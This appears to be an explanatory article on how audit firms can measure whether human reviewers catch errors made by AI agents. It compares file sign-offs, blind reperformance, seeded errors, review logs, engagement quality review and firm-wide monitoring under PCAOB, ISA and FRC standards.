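In EY's survey, 6% of organisations said they could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Among those in this group that reported a wrong action by an agent, 77% had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% among the other organisations. So even in the better-equipped group, nearly a quarter had let at least one wrong action through or could not say they had stopped them all. The group has only about 105 members, and the answers come from leaders describing their own organisations. EY also sells services that help companies control AI, and it acknowledges that the survey shows correlation, not causation.

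The accounting firm Grant Thornton, which also advises on AI, surveyed nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders in 2026. Alkan reported that 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days, and only one in five had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure.

Both surveys concern the companies that auditors examine, not the auditors' own agents. In EY's survey, 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. At such a company, one agent may have agreed the contract and another copied its terms into the invoice, so the documents could match and both be wrong.

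## How to judge whether a review was good enough

Suppose a senior auditor has signed the year-end sales workpaper and one of the agent's 25 shipping dates is still wrong. The partner would want to know whether the senior reviewed the table, whether that review could have found the wrong date, and how many similar errors got through. The audit file shows only whether a review took place. To answer the other two questions, a firm has to test its reviewers or redo some of the work, and audit firms have said little publicly about doing either.

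### What the audit file can show

The usual test of an audit file comes from AS 1215, which requires that an experienced auditor new to the audit be able to follow the work. The PCAOB took this idea from the American standard for government audits, and the international standard, ISA 230, has nearly the same test. A firm can apply it by giving the sales workpaper to an auditor from another team who knows the industry but isn't allowed to question the people who did the work. That auditor should be able to identify the 25 sales and the documents that supported each one.

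This takes a few hours at most, and firms' internal inspectors do something similar when they read completed files. It is good at finding gaps in the documentation but often misses errors, because a table that gives invoice dates as shipping dates is as easy to follow as a correct one.

ISA 230 requires slightly more documentation of the review than AS 1215 does. The record must include the extent of the review as well as the reviewer's name and the date, although not every workpaper needs its own signature.

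A sign-off is good evidence that a review took place, since a false one would be misconduct, but it doesn't show that the review could have found an error. To notice the January shipment, the senior needed the shipping record, enough knowledge to see why the date mattered, and time to check it. A name and a date don't show that the senior had any of these. The PCAOB already applies similar reasoning to preparers, whose initials beside the steps of an audit programme are not enough without proper documentation. Under AS 1215, the file must clearly demonstrate that the preparer did the work, but it needs only a name and a date for the review.

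A firm could close much of this gap by having reviewers note which items they compared with the originals. A note such as "Agreed 7 of 25 shipping dates to the carrier's records, including all from 27 to 31 December" takes a minute to write, and a later reader can check it.

Such records need to reach the file quickly, because PCAOB rules give the team only 14 days after the report's release to assemble it. After that, nobody may delete anything, and any addition must include a date, a name and a reason. If someone later doubts that the team did the work, an oral explanation alone is not enough, and the firm needs other persuasive evidence. The firm has to keep the file for seven years, so if the software supplier deletes the agent's record of opened documents sooner, the firm should save that record in the file.

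### What the FRC asks firms to document about AI tools

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) divides the documentation between the firm's central records and the audit file. The central records cover what the tool does, how the firm tested it, which versions the firm approved, and what training it offers, including ways to counter automation bias. The audit file records the tool version used on that audit, the data and prompts the team entered, why the tool suited the client, and how the team used the output to reach a conclusion.

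The list does not include how the team checked the output. A file could contain every item on it and still not show whether anyone compared a shipping date with the original. The FRC stresses that the guidance is not prescriptive and that firms are bound only by the standards, so the usual requirement to record who reviewed the work still applies.

A team that runs a tool several times may judge whether to document each run or only the last. If an agent reports three exceptions on Monday and none on Tuesday, the difference is worth explaining. AS 1215 would require an American team to keep information that contradicts its final conclusion on a significant matter, so the team could not always discard Monday's run.

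The guidance also treats tools that perform audit procedures differently from tools that only draft workpapers. An agent that matches invoices to shipping records is performing a procedure, so the auditor should document its use in the audit file. If the agent only wrote up a junior auditor's results, the file may not need to mention it, and an inspector might never learn that it was involved.

One of the FRC's examples shows what a useful record of checking looks like. At an imaginary firm, a tool flags accounting entries that are unusual for the company. The auditors must investigate each high-risk entry and understand why the tool found it unusual. Some flagged entries have values that are uncommon for their description, but the values turn out to be correct. The auditors realise that the fault may lie in other entries with the same description, which the tool did not flag. They examine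 those and find genuine transactions with the wrong descriptions. They then document why they think the problem goes no further. A reader of the file can see that the review could catch the tool's mistakes, because the file records one that the auditors found.

### Redoing a sample without seeing the agent's answers

Reperformance means doing the work again. Suppose an agent has matched 1,000 sales, and a senior has reviewed and corrected the resulting table. The firm picks 100 sales at random and asks another auditor to work out the right answers from the source documents without seeing the table. Someone then compares these answers with the table and goes back to the documents wherever they differ.

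If four of the 100 rows are still wrong, the estimated residual error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 10%. The firm can also estimate the detection rate if it kept the agent's original table. If the senior had correctly changed six of those 100 rows, the agent made ten errors and the senior found 60% of them. Ten errors are too few to estimate this rate reliably, and its confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%.

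Of the methods in this section, reperformance measures most directly how many errors remain in real work. It still misses errors that both auditors and the agent would make, such as accepting a wrong date in a shipping record that the client altered. The second auditor will also repeat the agent's poor choice of evidence if the firm provides only the documents the agent used. It is better to provide the test's objective and access to all the client's files.

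At five minutes a sale, redoing 100 sales takes a little over eight hours. Redoing a whole revenue workpaper could take longer.

Auditors know reperformance well from testing their clients' controls. When a firm releases a new tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often also carry out the alternative procedures in full, according to the FRC. This gives the firm human answers to compare with the tool's, provided that nobody looked at the tool's answers first. No large firm appears to have described using blind reperformance afterwards to find out what its reviewers miss.

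A variation that takes less work needs only two separate reviews of the same table. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, eight of which are the same. The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, those 10 errors are two-thirds of a total of about 15. The two reviewers found 14 different errors between them, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to see, which is likely when an agent has chosen plausible but weak evidence.

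### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with fake threats during ordinary shifts. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots the threat and presses a button, a message explains that the object was artificial. Another message appears if the screener misses it. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and the screeners get practice at finding objects they might otherwise not see for years.

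This kind of practice matters because people tend to overlook rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Comparing dates is a different task, so the effect in auditing may be larger or smaller. But a senior who has opened 300 shipping records without finding an error has a similar reason to stop looking closely. As agents improve and their errors become rarer, the remaining errors could become harder for people to catch.

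An audit firm should adapt the airports' method, because a fake gun disappears from the screen but a false shipping date left in a live file could affect the conclusion about revenue. It is safer to plant errors in a copy of a workpaper and give the copy to a reviewer as normal work. The errors should resemble those the firm's agents make. The firm should also leave some unusual but correct rows in the copy and count how often the reviewer wrongly changes them.

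A firm can plant errors in the work under review to measure what share a reviewer catches, which it cannot learn from the audit file. The result applies only to the kinds of errors planted, and it doesn't show whether any real workpaper is right. The reviewer may also be more careful if they suspect a test.

Seeding errors at a realistic rate makes the test long. If one row in 20 is wrong, a test with 20 seeded errors needs 400 rows, which would take more than 13 hours to review at two minutes each. Putting all 20 errors into 50 rows would cut the review to 100 minutes, but the reviewer would probably catch a larger share of errors than in real work because they would be so common.

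Researchers have used planted errors in audit experiments for decades, but no audit firm appears to have said publicly that it tests its reviewers this way. The FRC's example uses ambiguous contracts to test the tool, not the person who reviews its work.

### What 14 out of 20 establishes

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors and a senior finds 14. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. A senior whose true rate was 46% would have a 2.5% chance of finding 14 or more, and one whose true rate was 88% would have a 2.5% chance of finding 14 or fewer.

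This range is too wide for most decisions. If an agent gets 10% of rows wrong and the senior reviews every row, a detection rate of 70% leaves 3% of rows wrong. The figure is 5.4% at the low end of the range and 1.2% at the high end. A firm that wanted to keep it below 5% could not tell from this test whether it had succeeded.

The test is also weak at comparing people. On a test with 20 errors, two reviewers who each find 60% of errors on average would differ by four or more about one time in four. So if a colleague finds 10 of the same 20 errors, four fewer than the senior, a firm that rewards the senior and retrains the colleague might be acting on luck.

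A margin of about ten percentage points either way would take roughly 80 errors, and a margin of five points about 320. Airports can collect that many results because screeners look at many bags in a shift. An audit senior reviews far fewer workpapers, so a firm would do better to pool results across seniors. If ten seniors together found 140 of 200 errors, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%. That interval is for the group's average and is little guide to how well any one senior performs. The true range is also wider if the seniors differ much in ability, as those in the earlier experiments did.

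An overall detection rate can also hide a low rate for the errors that matter most. Suppose ten of the original 20 errors were miscopied numbers and ten were poor choices of evidence. The senior might have found all ten miscopied numbers but only four of the poor choices. The overall rate would still be 70%, but the rate for poor choices would be 40%, with an interval from 12% to 74%. If the agent copies numbers well but chooses evidence badly, the 40% is the relevant figure, and ten errors are far too few to estimate it.

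A test with twenty errors can still reveal a serious problem. If a senior found only three, the interval for their detection rate would run from 3% to 38%, and the firm would have good reason to stop relying on that person's review alone.

### What review software records

Software can record how long a reviewer had the workpaper open, which source documents they opened, and which of the agent's answers they changed. These records cost little once the software exists and cover real work continuously. The large firms don't appear to have said whether they use such records to judge reviewers.

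Records of review time and files opened are most useful for showing that a review was inadequate. A senior who approved 25 rows in 40 seconds did not compare them with 25 shipping records. A senior who never opened a shipping record during the review could not have noticed a wrong date, unless they had seen the records elsewhere. A long review time proves less, because the workpaper may have been open while the senior was doing something else. Setting a minimum time would mostly lead people to leave the workpaper open longer.

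The share of answers that reviewers correct is harder to interpret, because it depends on both the agent and the reviewer. If reviewers check everything and make no wrong changes, then:

correction rate = agent's error rate × reviewer's detection rate

Two teams could each correct 1.8% of rows and have logs that look the same, yet leave very different numbers of errors. If the first team's agent gets 2% of rows wrong and the reviewer finds 90% of the errors, 0.2% of rows stay wrong. If the second team's agent gets 9% wrong and the reviewer finds 20% of the errors, 7.2% stay wrong, which is 36 times the first team's rate.

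A correction rate that falls after an update is just as ambiguous, because the agent may be making fewer mistakes or the reviewers may have grown used to approving its work. The students who tested a chatbot, for example, rarely edited the AI-drafted reports. To tell which explanation is right, a firm has to measure either the agent's error rate, by reperforming a random sample of its work, or the reviewers' detection rate, by planting errors.

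A high correction rate doesn't prove that a review was good, because reviewers who distrust AI may overrule correct answers. Someone should check a sample of the overrides against the source documents and count how many made the workpaper worse.

### The engagement quality review

Every audit of an American listed company has an engagement quality review. An experienced auditor from outside the team discusses the audit with the partner, reads selected documents, and evaluates the significant judgements and conclusions. The firm cannot release its report until the reviewer approves. ISQM 1 also requires such a review for audits of listed companies. The reviewer's time is expensive, but the firm has to pay for it whether or not the team uses AI.

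In this review, the quality reviewer reads the conclusions near the top of the file. For the sales test, the reviewer might read a memo concluding that the company recorded December revenue in the right year, but would have no particular reason to open 25 shipping records. If the agent's mistake produced a clean table, the memo would look fine too.

The quality reviewer could still help by asking why the partner thought the checking was sufficient. If revenue is a significant risk and an agent did most of the matching, the depth of human review is an important judgement. The partner could give the agent's error rate on similar documents and say which rows the senior compared with the originals. Saying that the firm certified the tool would be a weaker answer. PCAOB rules already require a record of which documents the quality reviewer read, which is more precise than what they require for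 an ordinary sign-off.

### Monitoring across the firm

Firms must also monitor the quality of their audits as a whole. ISQM 1, in force since December 2022, requires a firm to inspect at least one completed audit for each engagement partner on a cycle the firm chooses. For American firms that serve unlisted companies, the AICPA's *SQMS 1* has a corresponding section on monitoring.

The American equivalent for listed companies is the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the latest changes to it on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The changes did not move the start date, according to Prickett (2026) in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*. The standard is not retrospective,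 so it has not yet produced evidence about how well firms supervise agents.

Under QC 1000, firms must also inspect a completed audit for each partner, and a firm that takes longer than three years to cover every partner must justify the delay. Partners should not be able to predict every detail, such as which audit the inspectors will choose and when. Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies should monitor some audits in progress, which lets inspectors send back a faulty workpaper before investors see the report.

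The minimum amount of inspection is small. A partner who signs six audits a year signs 18 in three years, and the firm may inspect only one of them. If the inspectors look at a third of that file, any given workpaper from those audits has about a 2% chance of being inspected. Even EY's own inspections covered only about 1% of its audits in 2025, presumably at considerable cost.

Inspectors who read only the file are also limited by what it records. They can confirm that the senior signed the sales workpaper, but they would have to open the shipping records to find out what the senior missed. QC 1000 lets firms add blind reperformance or seeded errors to their monitoring but doesn't specifically require either. The PCAOB's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026) also allows a firm to cover a group of AI tools with a single set of policies. That saves paperwork, but the monitoring still has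 to distinguish between uses, because agents that do well on accounts payable often fail on revenue.

The amendments announced by the PCAOB (2026) narrow the search for repeated problems. A firm that finds a deficiency on one audit has to look for similar ones on other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. This seems reasonable for a junior auditor's isolated mistake. But an agent may make the same mistake on every audit that uses it, so a firm should check other audits even if the first case seems minor.

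The PCAOB also dropped a plan to bring an outsider into the largest firms' quality control to evaluate each firm's judgements about its own system. CAQ (2026), which represents American audit firms, argued that the role was costly and that nobody had shown it would add enough benefit beyond ISQM 1's existing requirements to justify the expense. One board member thought the case for dropping it was not obvious, especially for firms with more than 500 listed clients, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. The outsider could have asked what evidence the firm had that its seniors catch AI agents' errors, but would not have reviewed workpapers.

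### Which method answers which question

| Method | Was the work reviewed? | Could the reviewer have found an error? | Did errors get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and sign-off | Yes: by whom and when | Not unless the reviewer noted what they compared | No |
| Blind reperformance of reviewed work | No | Partly, if the firm kept the agent's original answers | Yes, with an estimated rate |
| Seeded errors | Only for the test copy | Yes, for the kinds of errors planted | No |
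| Review time, documents opened and corrections | Yes, in more detail than a sign-off | Can show that they could not, but not that they could | No |
| Engagement quality review | Partly, for significant matters | No | Sometimes, in major judgements |
| Firm-wide monitoring | Yes, for the audits selected | Only if inspectors add a test of reviewers | Sometimes, if inspectors open the source documents |
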